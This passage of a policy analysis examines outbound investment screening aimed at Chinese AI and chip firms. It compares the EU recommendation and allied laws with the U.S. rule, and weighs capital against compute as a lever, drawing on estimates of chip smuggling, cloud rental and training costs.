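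The public can comment until 7 December, and the U.S. Treasury will publish the comments. Ryan Majerus, a former American trade official, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process". Before the Treasury finalized the 2025 rule, it made some changes, such as rewriting the exception for passive fund investors.

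## Europe and other American allies

If the American rule bars a Californian fund from investing in a Chinese AI company, a fund in Amsterdam can usually buy the shares instead, as long as no American controls that fund or directs the deal. The rule's effect on Chinese companies therefore depends partly on what other governments do. The European Union has only asked its member states to find out what their companies invest in abroad.

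### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, raised the issue of outbound investment in its economic security strategy of June 2023 and set up a group of national experts a month later. The group confirmed that member states did not systematically collect data on individual deals. Less than two weeks after the American rule took effect, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2025/63 of 15 January 2025 on reviewing outbound investments* (2025) asked them to start doing so.

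The recommendation covers the same three technologies as the 2025 American rule, but it draws the boundaries differently. Its chip category is very broad and includes the chemicals, gases and wafers that chip factories use. Its AI category is narrow. It covers only generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, and only if they meet one of these conditions:

- Training took more than 10^25 operations, which is also the American threshold for a ban.
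- A significant part of the training data was biological or genomic.
- The developer designed the system for use in biotechnology, space or defence.

Under this definition, the review would probably not cover facial recognition from Megvii and SenseTime, which identifies people but generates nothing. The American rule covers such companies if they build systems for mass surveillance. The review would also not cover DeepSeek's V3, judging by the model's main training run.

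The Commission's recommendation covers takeovers, mergers, joint ventures, new subsidiaries and transfers of know-how. It covers venture capital only if the investor brings intangible benefits and either has expertise in one of the three technologies or has invested in them before. The list of those benefits is very close to the one in Biden's executive order. The recommendation leaves out investors who take no control and only want a financial return.

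Suppose a fund in Munich that already owns shares in several AI companies buys a tenth of a Beijing start-up, which has trained a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fund also plans to advise the founders, the German government should collect the following information:

- who the parties are, where they are incorporated and who ultimately owns them
- the type and approximate value of the deal, the size of the stake and the voting rights
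- the products and technologies involved
- any agreements on joint research, licensing or moving key staff
- the date of the deal and the parties' other deals, past and announced
- any EU or national public money the investor has received for these technologies

German officials would then assess whether the deal creates a security risk, considering among other things how mature the technology is and whether China already has it. But even if they found a serious risk, the recommendation would not give them the power to stop the deal. Governments are supposed to use their existing powers where possible, such as export controls on products with both civilian and military uses, but these do not help much against a fund that sends only money and advice.

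The review covers deals completed since 1 January 2021, and earlier ones if they are especially worrying. An American notice usually concerns a single recent deal, so the European review could give a much better picture of how investment has changed, but that depends on how governments get the information. The Commission let them choose between voluntary and mandatory reporting, and Sidley noted that most had no system for collecting the information. Under voluntary reporting, an investor with an awkward deal has little reason to mention it.

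### Why the recommendation binds nobody and names no country

A recommendation has no binding force under the EU treaties. The Commission presented this one as a temporary exercise to find out whether Europe had a problem that existing laws did not solve. A binding rule would have been hard to justify because nobody had the data to show whether such a problem existed.

The recommendation is also "country-neutral", so it covers a European chip company's new factory in Arizona as well as one in Shanghai. But governments may concentrate on riskier countries, and the Commission told them to consider a country's past behaviour, including violations of the UN Charter, a description that most obviously fits Russia. Leaving China unnamed avoids an argument among member states that depend on Chinese trade to different degrees, although the Commission did not give this as a reason.

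A binding rule would face two legal difficulties. The treaties give the EU exclusive power over trade policy, including foreign direct investment, but leave national security to each member state, and an outbound rule would involve both. They also protect the movement of capital between the EU and the rest of the world, so a government that stopped the Munich fund would have to justify the restriction, for example on grounds of public security. Wolters Kluwer's *EU Commission's New Outbound Investment Recommendation* raised the concern that even the current approach might undermine free trade and the free movement of capital.

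European governments strongly defend their powers over investment screening, as the EU's rules on inbound investment show. In 2025 a draft report in the European Parliament proposed letting the Commission overrule national decisions on foreign takeovers. The European Policy Centre's *Sharpening Europe’s economic security tools* predicted that member states would prevent this, and they did. The regulation passed in June 2026 requires every member state to screen a common set of sensitive sectors, including AI, but keeps "sole national responsibility for screening decisions", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026).

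That reform has also been slow. The Commission proposed it in January 2024, and all member states must have screening systems in 2028 (Pandiello, 2026, *EU tightens foreign investment net, but capitals keep final say*). At the same pace, an outbound law proposed in early 2027 would apply from 2031, when the models that worry officials today will be long out of date.

### What happened to the reports

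Member states submitted their progress reports in July 2025, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Their full reports, with the results of the reviews and any risks found, were due by 30 June 2026. No findings from either set appear to be public, and it is unclear how many governments met the June deadline. Less public information is therefore available in Europe than in the United States, where the Treasury has at least disclosed a rough number of notices.

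The reports may have had to stay secret, since they could include details of individual companies' deals. The Commission told governments to protect the data and to classify it where necessary. But the Commission could still publish totals, and without them nobody outside government can judge whether Europe needs a law.

The European Commission has not proposed an instrument for outbound investment. Its December 2025 policy paper, *Strengthening EU economic security*, lists the recommendation among the EU's existing tools. The new measures it announces include watching for start-ups vulnerable to hostile foreign buyers and monitoring small foreign stakes in sensitive industries, but no such instrument. The Commission also plans to collect more information from member states. The German Marshall Fund's *Too Little to Meet the Moment* expected many governments to resist this, and the same reluctance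 could weaken the outbound review.

In June 2026 the *Joint statement by the European Parliament and the Commission* (2026) announced a further initiative on investment, which would set conditions for foreigners investing in Europe. The statement does not mention European investment abroad. European politicians currently seem to worry more about Chinese companies buying or building factories in Europe than about European funds backing Chinese start-ups.

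This doesn't rule out a proposal. Cleary Gottlieb's *The EU Commission Urges Member States to Review Outbound Investments* had expected no policy decision before the second half of 2026 anyway. Dechert suggested that an EU law might list sensitive activities but leave its scope largely to member states. The rules could then differ a lot between countries, so a fund restricted by the Dutch rules might be able to invest from Luxembourg.

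### Protecting technology or withholding capital

A government may restrict outbound investment because it fears losing its own technology or wants to deny a rival money and help. For example, a German chipmaker that builds a factory in Shanghai may have to share its methods with a local partner. When a Californian fund buys shares in DeepSeek, the worry is that its money or advice will strengthen DeepSeek.

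Most European discussion of outbound investment concerns chipmakers that invest abroad. *Outbound Investment Screening in the EU* (Boban, 2025), a University of Vienna thesis, describes how a country that is behind in a technology can invite foreign companies to invest and then compel them to share what they know with a state-owned company. An outbound rule based on this concern would apply to investors based on what they know, and could exempt a pension fund that knows nothing about chips.

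The Commission's recommendation focuses mostly on technology "leakage", but it also includes the concern that European investment may speed up the development of critical technologies in countries that could use them against the EU or to undermine peace. This second concern is close to the American rationale and explains why the recommendation covers venture capital at all.

Other American partners have laws that affect outbound investment, but most of them protect domestic technology.

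**Taiwan** has the strongest power to restrict outbound investment. Its law on relations with mainland China requires residents and companies to get government permission to invest there, although small investments may need only a declaration. The law covers capital as well as technology, so a Taiwanese fund would need approval to buy part of a private Beijing AI start-up. The government did approve a $3 billion factory in Nanjing in 2016 for TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, under a policy that kept mainland factories at least one generation behind those in Taiwan.

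**South Korea** controls the transfer abroad of what it calls national core technologies. A company that developed one with public research money needs permission before exporting it, including to its own foreign factory. In December 2017 the government approved LG Display's plan to use its advanced screen technology at a plant in Guangzhou, with conditions. These controls don't cover a Korean fund that buys shares in a Chinese AI company without transferring such a technology.

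**The United Kingdom** can screen some outbound deals under its National Security and Investment Act, which took full effect in January 2022. The government can block deals that give someone control of sensitive assets, including intellectual property, or of a foreign company that does business in Britain. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. Guidance in 2024 confirmed that the Act can apply when a British company puts technology into a foreign joint venture. A small stake in a Chinese start-up would usually fall outside the Act, because the investor would not gain enough control.

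Boban points out that **Japan** was screening outbound investment in the second half of the twentieth century. Its foreign exchange law requires investors to give advance notice of investments in a few industries, such as weapons, narcotics, fishing and leather goods, and lets the finance minister order changes. The list reflects older concerns and does not restrict ordinary investment in AI.

| | What the government can do | If one of its funds buys a tenth of a private Beijing AI start-up |
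|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 rule (in force) | Ban some deals, require notice of others | Depends on the start-up's technology |
| EU recommendation | Collect information and assess risks | Reviewed in some cases, but the recommendation gives no power to block |
| Taiwan | Approve or refuse | Needs permission |
| South Korea | Approve or refuse transfers of core technology | Not covered unless such technology goes with the money |
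| United Kingdom | Block a deal or attach conditions | Usually not covered |
| Japan | Require notice in a few industries and order changes | Not covered |

Apart from Taiwan, none of these governments would normally stop a fund from taking an American investor's place.

### How much non-American money there is

Suppose a Chinese start-up is raising $20 million, and an American fund that would have supplied $5 million has to withdraw. If a Dutch fund buys the same shares at the same price, the start-up loses only the American investor's advice, contacts and reputation. If the start-up has to lower the price to attract the Dutch fund, the founders also give up a larger part of the company. In both cases, the American fund loses the entire opportunity to invest.

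There is no good figure for how much foreigners other than Americans invest in Chinese AI, but Weinstein and Luong's data allow a rough upper limit. Between 2015 and 2021, Chinese AI companies raised about $70 billion in 1,898 deals with no American investor. About 150 of those deals, worth at most $20 billion in total, included other foreign investors, and the rest had only Chinese investors.

Like the 37% figure for American investors, the $20 billion counts the full value of each funding round. It also excludes deals in which Americans and other foreigners both invested. More recent figures for foreign investment in Chinese start-ups are less specific, because they cover every industry and include American investors.

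Based on these numbers, allied governments probably could not take much money away from the leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek alone raised more in 2026, mostly from Chinese investors, than that upper limit, which covers the entire industry over seven years. Allied restrictions might matter more for a young company that has lost its American backers and wants an investor with contacts abroad.

A common European rule would also not cover the Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which are outside EU law. These funds are the investors best placed to invest very large sums, and they have already backed Chinese developers. An agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates might therefore affect a company like Moonshot more than one between the United States and the EU.

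### American pressure on partners

The United States began seeking allied support for outbound investment screening before it had its own rule. In May 2023 it persuaded the other G7 countries to declare that measures on outbound investment "could be important" to complement export controls and inbound screening, but the declaration did not commit any country to adopt such measures.

Trade negotiations gave the Trump administration more leverage. In August 2025 the United States and the EU issued a joint statement on the terms of a trade deal, in which they promised to cooperate on reviews of inbound and outbound investment. Cooperation can mean as little as exchanging information, and the statement does not require the EU to ban anything. The statement changed little. Four months later, the Commission's policy paper left the recommendation on outbound investment as it was.

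The American rule gives allies a reason to adopt their own outbound screening. The Treasury can exempt certain deals involving a foreign country if it decides that the country adequately addresses the same risks. A government with its own screening could therefore spare its companies some of the trouble of having American shareholders, but it would have to build the system before knowing whether the Treasury would accept it.

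Washington can also put pressure on investors directly. In a February 2025 memorandum, the president promised investors from partner countries faster approval for deals in the United States if they avoided working with American adversaries. This could influence a Gulf fund that wants to buy American technology companies, even if its own government never passes an outbound screening law.

A case from 2024 suggests that this kind of pressure can work. In February, G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that needed American chips and partners, said it had sold its Chinese investments. Two months later, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. However, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority agreed to buy shares in MiniMax's listing in January 2026. G42 had much more to lose from American disapproval than a sovereign wealth fund that does not build AI systems itself.

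The EU's *Blocking Statute* gives it some protection against American pressure by forbidding European companies to comply with certain foreign laws. It applies only to the laws it lists, which mostly concern sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission said in December 2025 that it would review the statute to make it a more credible deterrent. Nothing in its plan suggests that it intends to add the American investment rule, and doing so would forbid European funds to comply with a rule that their American executives must obey.

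### The European argument

European business groups have mostly opposed a new law on outbound investment. BusinessEurope, which represents employers across the continent, thought the debate had been too short, and BDI, the main German industry federation, rejected the idea outright. Both argued that export controls and inbound screening already cover the risk. The European Policy Centre replied that a company can pass on skills and techniques through an investment without exporting a controlled product. It also thought monitoring such investments might show that the problem was small or did not exist.

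I think the objection is stronger against a law meant to protect European technology than against one meant to withhold capital. EU export controls already cover some technical assistance and transfers of know-how, so a law against technology leakage would fill fairly narrow gaps. Neither export controls nor inbound screening was designed to stop a European fund from helping a Chinese AI developer grow. Whether Europe should want to stop it depends on how much difference the fund makes, and it probably makes very little to a leading developer.

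Some companies would accept a narrow law. Technology Industries of Sweden's *Discussion paper regarding outbound investments* (2026), based partly on a workshop with its members, favors new legislation specific to outbound investment. The aim may be to limit the burden on companies, since a short list of forbidden activities is easier to accept than officials stretching older laws to cover investments.

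European companies also learn from China. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Förslag om utgående investeringsgranskning* (2026) cites OECD figures showing that Chinese spending on research and development grew by 8.7% in 2023, faster than in the EU or the United States. It concludes that China matters to Swedish companies' research as well as to their trade and manufacturing. A Swedish company that opens a laboratory in Shanghai may gain more knowledge than it passes on to China. A rule meant to prevent leakage by discouraging such laboratories could make European technology worse.

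## Capital compared with compute: exclusion and information

Chinese and Gulf investors, and for now European ones, can buy the shares that an American fund has to give up. A developer that loses access to Nvidia's best chips has far fewer alternative suppliers. Few writers have directly compared capital and compute. Sastry and colleagues rated compute, data, algorithms and talent on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration, but they did not rate money.

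*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats finance as part of AI governance. In its account, finance pays for data centres (the link from finance to infrastructure, written F → I), and investors' expectations then push developers to automate faster. It does not address whether a government can more easily withhold capital or compute.

In *The Global Compute Cartel*, published in a personal newsletter, karimalmansour argues that owners can move capital between countries on paper, whereas export controls apply to a chip design even if its owner registers in Singapore. The argument concerns investment treaties, under which an investor can change nationality by setting up a new holding company. The American outbound rule is harder to escape this way because it also depends on who owns a company, but it doesn't cover investors with no American ties.

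### Suppliers of chips and suppliers of money

Sastry and colleagues pointed to two bottlenecks besides ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC had about 90% of the market for making advanced chips for outside customers in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre AI chips. Nvidia also supplied 90% of China's AI compute before the export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

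Chinese factories are eroding this advantage, although it is hard to say how fast. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecasts that the chipmaker SMIC will have advanced capacity for 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. A quarter of the 2027 capacity could make millions of the silicon dies in Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Epoch AI was less impressed by Huawei's output, because many chips had defects and the supply was spread across many developers, which makes very large training runs difficult. A forum post, *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, puts Chinese AI chips three to five years behind American ones in manufacturing.

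If China closes the gap in AI chips, a government that wants to control compute has limited time to do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways of building controls into AI hardware. A reliable meter on the chip itself would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, and by then China may not need foreign chips.

Nobody has comparable control over the supply of money. Weinstein and Luong counted 167 American investors in Chinese AI alone, and most deals included no American investor. DeepSeek found plenty of patient capital, money that can wait years for a return, in China. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that investors in its first round accepted a five-year ban on selling and had no voting rights. Tran lists patient capital alongside advanced chips as expensive and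 geographically concentrated, which may be true for a small start-up.

The one exception was China's state AI fund, which invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its voting rights. Tencent, China Mobile and a few other investors also appear repeatedly in the large Chinese funding rounds, and the Chinese government has influence over all of them. Capital for Chinese developers may therefore be fairly concentrated, but in a way that helps Beijing more than Washington.

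### Chips that reach Chinese developers anyway

The American government depends on manufacturers, dealers and cloud companies to withhold chips from Chinese customers. Some of these suppliers have sold or rented chips to those customers anyway.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 *H100-equivalents* into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country.

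Epoch estimated the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to Chinese buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case involves employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. After adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, Epoch got a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China's grey market by their likely sales and got a median of about 700,000.

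The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods draw on some of the same cases. The first method also depends on a guess about what share of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch put anywhere between 10% and 80%. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier made a lower estimate, with a median for 2024 of about 140,000 chips, or 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, and a range of 1% to 40% (CNAS 2025).

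Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, although the figures don't prove it.

A Chinese company can also use chips that never enter China. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asian data centres. Epoch's smuggling figures don't include these chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025 were available to rent. Chinese companies could have rented at most that many, and surely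 rented far fewer.

Such rentals were generally legal when Tencent made its deal. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is too early to say how well the rule works.

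The "high" rating that Sastry and colleagues gave compute for excludability therefore looks generous for an opponent as large as China. But smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the controls can still reduce how many chips a Chinese developer gets for its money.

Another advantage of compute for a government is that access to it can be ended. A cloud company can cut off an existing customer, but an investor who has paid for new shares can't take the money back. Selling the shares to somebody else doesn't reduce the company's cash.

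### How much withheld money is replaced

The effect of withholding money depends on how much of it other investors supply:

net loss of funding = share withheld × (1 − share replaced)

Weinstein and Luong's 37% is an upper bound on the American share of the money that Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2021. Nobody has measured how much of the American money other investors would have replaced if the United States had withheld all of it. If they had replaced 80%, the companies would have lost at most 0.37 × 0.2, or about 7%, of their funding. The loss would have been at most about 18% at 50% replacement, and under 2% at 95%.

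The American share has also fallen since then, to about 1% of private investment in China across all industries in 2024, according to early figures. If the share in AI was similar, Chinese developers would lose at most about 1% of their funding if American investment stopped, even if nobody replaced it.

An average like this hides large differences between companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot raised more than they set out to, so their replaced share was probably close to 100%. A founder looking for a first $500,000 may know only two investors who understand the idea, and if one of them is American, the founder could lose half the round. The formula also leaves out delay and worse terms, such as repurchase clauses.

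By the same arithmetic, chips are the better target. If the United States withheld the 90% of Chinese compute that once came from Nvidia, China would have to replace about 92% of it to limit its loss to 7%. If it replaced only 80%, it would lose 18% of its compute, more than twice the loss of capital at the same replacement rate. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, since the American controls have always let some chips through.

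### An investor's skill and reputation

Advice, contacts and reputation are harder to replace than money. A venture partner can sit on only so many boards, so her time is scarce, as a chip's is. Few funds have a reputation that gets companies introductions in both Beijing and California. Investors' skill resembles talent, which Sastry and colleagues rated medium on excludability and low on quantifiability, and similar ratings seem about right for investors' skill.

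A government that stops an American fund from joining the next funding round can't take back what the fund has already taught people. A Chinese investor's endorsement may also work as well inside China, where a stake held by Tencent or the national AI fund would probably reassure a city official at least as much as one held by an American fund.

DeepSeek's first funding round suggests that a strong company may not want investors' guidance. Most of its investors had to put their money into a partnership run by Liang, the founder, which gave them almost no say in the company. Guidance from American investors would therefore have been of little use to DeepSeek.

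That leaves young companies, particularly those that want customers or staff abroad. They may replace a much smaller share of the help they lose than of the money. Even then, losing a lot of help might have little effect on the models they build.

### How much training a funding round can buy

Because compute costs money, a company's funding gives a rough upper limit on the size of the models it can train. Take a company that raises $100 million and rents H100 chips at $2 an hour. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is 40% of its theoretical speed, the sum is:

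$100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours

50 million × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations

That is seven times the training threshold above which the 2025 rule, still in force, bans investment.

The $2 price is out of date. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that one-year contracts for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 and the typical advertised price was $3.53. The most recent figure, published on 28 November in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), is $2.95. At that price, $100 million buys about 5 × 10^25 operations.

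Newer chips don't raise the limit. The B200 does roughly two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, judging by Epoch's conversions, but it costs more than three times as much, at $9.52 an hour.

By the same calculation, at $2.95 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $20 million, and one of 10^23 operations, the threshold for a notice, costs about $200,000. The main training run for DeepSeek's V3 would cost about $7 million.

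Most companies train far less than their funding would allow, because they also pay salaries, buy data, run experiments and serve customers. Serving customers, known as *inference*, can take most of the chips. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's estimate that inference took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and estimates of 80% to 90% from Nvidia and Amazon. If a company spends half of its $100 million on chips and uses 40% of their time for training, it can perform just under 10^25 operations. That puts its model just below the ban threshold, whereas spending the full sum on training would put it at about five times the threshold.

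Manus is a more extreme case. Benchmark's $75 million round could have paid for about 4 × 10^25 operations, yet Manus built its product on other companies' models and may have trained very little itself.

A limit based on a company's announced funding can also be too low, because the company may have revenue, loans, earlier savings or a rich parent that outsiders don't know about. For DeepSeek before June 2026, that limit would have been zero. A limit holds only if it is based on the company's whole budget, which outsiders rarely know.

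Very large sums can't always be converted into compute because the chips may not be for sale. DeepSeek's first round of $7.4 billion would have paid for about 290,000 H100s for a year. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, so those chips would have equaled about a tenth of all the AI compute in China. Even small orders were hard to fill in early 2026, when half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 chips had none left.

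Chinese developers seem to be in this position now. Z.ai and Moonshot are not short of investors, but EconoTimes reports that American limits on computing could delay Z.ai's next model until 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

### What funding and chip counts reveal

Funding can reveal a project before anything else does. A start-up that has just raised its first round may have no chips, model or customers, but there is a record of its shareholders. Often the investors have also seen a plan for the money. The notices that American investors file with the Treasury contain some of this information, but only about 100 have been filed.

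Some of the information is public even when no American is involved. For example, Yicai Global found DeepSeek's latest investors in registration records. According to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), the listed luggage maker Anhui Korrun had to disclose a subsidiary's indirect investment in DeepSeek's first round, and its filing gave the size of the round and the valuation.

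DeepSeek is also the best example of how little funding reveals. It first raised outside money in June 2026, according to The Information, a year and a half after it released its V3 model. Anyone who watched only funding rounds would have missed one of the world's most important AI developers while it was becoming important. Funding rounds also reveal little about Alibaba's Qwen team, because a large company can pay for its models out of revenue.

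A chip count measures capacity more directly. Someone who knows that a company has 10,000 H100s can work out how large a model it could train in three months, without knowing what it pays its staff or where its money came from. However, the count doesn't show who owns the company or what it intends to build, and it misses companies that haven't bought any chips yet.

A register of chip owners may not identify who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, so such a register would show very little under either name. A companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, argues that the American government can't know how Chinese companies use compute unless cloud providers have to check who their customers are.

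Cloud providers already record much of what a government would want to know, including how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In tests that Ansari describes, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has tested it systematically on customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also split a job between several providers. Rules based on training compute, such as the EU's AI Act, still rely on developers to report their own figures.

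Investigators would learn most from information about both capital and compute. A laboratory with many more chips than its known funding could pay for must have another source of money, and that would have been a reason to look closely at DeepSeek and High-Flyer well before 2026. A company with a lot of money and no visible chips may be renting them abroad.

The table compares capital with compute. The compute ratings are adapted from those of Sastry and colleagues to reflect the newer evidence, and the other ratings are judgements based on the cases.

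| | Compute | Money | Investors' skill and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High for large clusters | Medium: records show many rounds but not a founder's own spending | Low: a board seat leaves a record, but most advice doesn't |
| Excludability | Medium to high, because of smuggling and renting | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | High for a disclosed round, low for what the company spends it on | Low |
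| Concentrated supply | High, but falling in China | Low | Medium |

### If training keeps getting cheaper

Capital and compute both become harder to use as controls on AI as developers learn to do more with less. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that algorithms improve by about 400% a year, so the same compute yields five times as much. Including falling hardware prices, he expected the cost of any given ability to fall about tenfold within a year. But the price of renting an H100 has risen recently, so even a fivefold drop is optimistic.

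Even so, if the cost of the chip time needed to train a given model falls by a factor of five each year, a model that costs $20 million to train today would cost about $4 million next year, $160,000 in three years and $32,000 in four. The last figure is below the $50,000 threshold in the rule that the Treasury proposed in October 2026. A training run of that size would keep 64 H100s busy for about a week. Those chips draw less than 100 kilowatts before cooling, so nobody would find them by looking for a large data centre.

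*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises this problem for compute, since a government has to monitor more and more chips if dangerous work needs fewer of them each year. The problem is worse for investments, because even a small cluster needs chips that only a few companies can design and make, whereas a founder can take $33,000 from savings.

Developers of the most capable models, however, have mostly used the savings to build larger ones. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026 fits that pattern. Cheaper training therefore makes it harder to keep existing abilities from spreading, but competing for the lead is still expensive.

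Chips also remain necessary after training. A popular model needs thousands of them to answer its users, however little it cost to train, so a government that controls the supply of chips can still limit how widely a developer offers the model. Investors matter less by that stage, because the developer can raise money by charging its users.

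## How investment rules work together with chip controls

Investment rules may have a role alongside chip controls even if chips are much easier to withhold than money. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) described President Biden's August 2023 order on outbound investment as a complement to the chip controls of October 2022.

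Investment rules fill two gaps in the chip controls. First, money and advice can reach a Chinese company without any controlled item crossing the border. Second, the controls work only while China can't make good substitutes. If SMIC and Huawei could supply every Chinese laboratory, refusing to sell Nvidia's chips would do little except cost American companies revenue.

Chip controls make this second gap worse. A laboratory that can't buy from Nvidia needs another supplier, so Chinese chipmakers gain customers and become better investments. Without an investment rule, American funds could profit by financing those chipmakers.

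### Walden's investment in SJSemi

SJSemi, which the Californian firm Walden backed in October 2021, began as a joint venture that SMIC helped to found. It packages chips, connecting the finished silicon to the circuits around it. Modern AI chips depend on advanced packaging to join the processor to its memory.

SJSemi was already on the Entity List when Walden invested more than $35 million in it. The 2025 rule now in force would have blocked the deal, because it covers chip packaging and bans such investments in companies on that list. For about four years before the rule, the United States restricted exports to SJSemi but still allowed Americans to invest in it.

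An earlier ban probably would not have held SJSemi back much. According to the newsletter AI Central, China launched its third national chip fund in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, more than 1,300 times what Walden invested. SJSemi could probably have replaced Walden's money, though a state fund would have had more trouble replacing the industry contacts of Walden's founder, Lip-Bu Tan, a former SMIC director.

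The 2025 rule is weaker against new chipmakers, which usually start with older generations of technology. An American can legally invest in such a company by filing a notice, and the proposed rule would keep that option. The company may have already spent the American money by the time it makes advanced chips.

### The 2022 limits on American persons

The October 2022 controls also require American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China, even if all the equipment is foreign. Support includes servicing a machine or arranging a shipment. One of the thresholds for advanced chips, logic chips at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, also appears in the 2025 investment rule.

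This early control on know-how covers some help that the 2025 investment rule misses. Today, an American director who helped SMIC plan an advanced production line would probably need a licence, whether or not his fund owned shares. The investment rule would apply only to the purchase of the shares.

The Commerce Department narrowed the limits a year later. According to Sandler, Travis &amp; Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the department wanted to keep blocking American support for advanced Chinese factories while avoiding unintended effects. The revision exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, because other export controls already cover those employers.

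The limits never covered foreign engineers. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron could continue servicing machines that SMIC uses for advanced chips. No equivalent limits apply to developers of ordinary AI models either. An American may need a licence to teach a Chinese chip factory to make better processors, but not to give a Chinese laboratory general advice on managing its researchers.

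### When a budget cut costs a laboratory chips

A simple model shows when withholding money adds something to withholding chips:

chips obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and the quantity available

Suppose a laboratory has $500 million and chips cost $40,000 each, so it can afford 12,500. An investment rule then cuts its budget by 20%, to $400 million. These numbers are illustrative.

| Price per chip | Quantity available | Chips with $500 million | Chips with $400 million | Chips lost |
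|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| $40,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| $60,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6,666 | 1,334 |
| $60,000 | 20,000 | 8,333 | 6,666 | 1,667 |

If investment rules cut a laboratory's $500 million chip budget by 20%, the effect would depend on how many chips it could buy. If only 8,000 were available at $40,000 each, the cut would change nothing, because they would cost $320 million and the laboratory would still have $400 million. Its budget would have to fall by more than 36% before it lost any chips. If 20,000 were available at the same price, the 20% cut would mean it could buy 2,500 fewer.

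The third row shows how the two tools can reinforce each other. Controls raise prices as well as reducing supply, as smugglers' markups show. At $60,000 a chip, the laboratory can still just afford all 8,000 chips without the budget cut, but with the cut it now buys 1,334 fewer.

The model covers one laboratory and is misleading when applied to a whole country. If China can get only a fixed number of chips, a rival will buy any that one laboratory can't afford. An investment rule therefore reduces the country's total only if it also reduces the number of chips available, which is a good reason to apply it to chipmakers as well as AI developers.

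Chips appear to limit DeepSeek and Moonshot more than money does, since both have plenty of money and neither can get all the chips it wants. A start-up that rents a few hundred chips is more likely to run out of money first. Chip controls therefore mostly affect large developers, while investment rules mostly affect small ones, and the two overlap less than the word "complement" suggests.

### What Nvidia may sell to China

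The United States relaxed its chip controls in January 2026. The Commerce Department's export office had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, it decides case by case on chips up to roughly that level. The seller has to certify several things, including that:

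- American customers will not face delays because of the sale
- total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave the United States

The last condition also raises the price. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States for testing, and they then incur a 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). If the tariff raised the price of a chip from $32,000 to $40,000, the laboratory in the model could buy 12,500 chips instead of 15,625.

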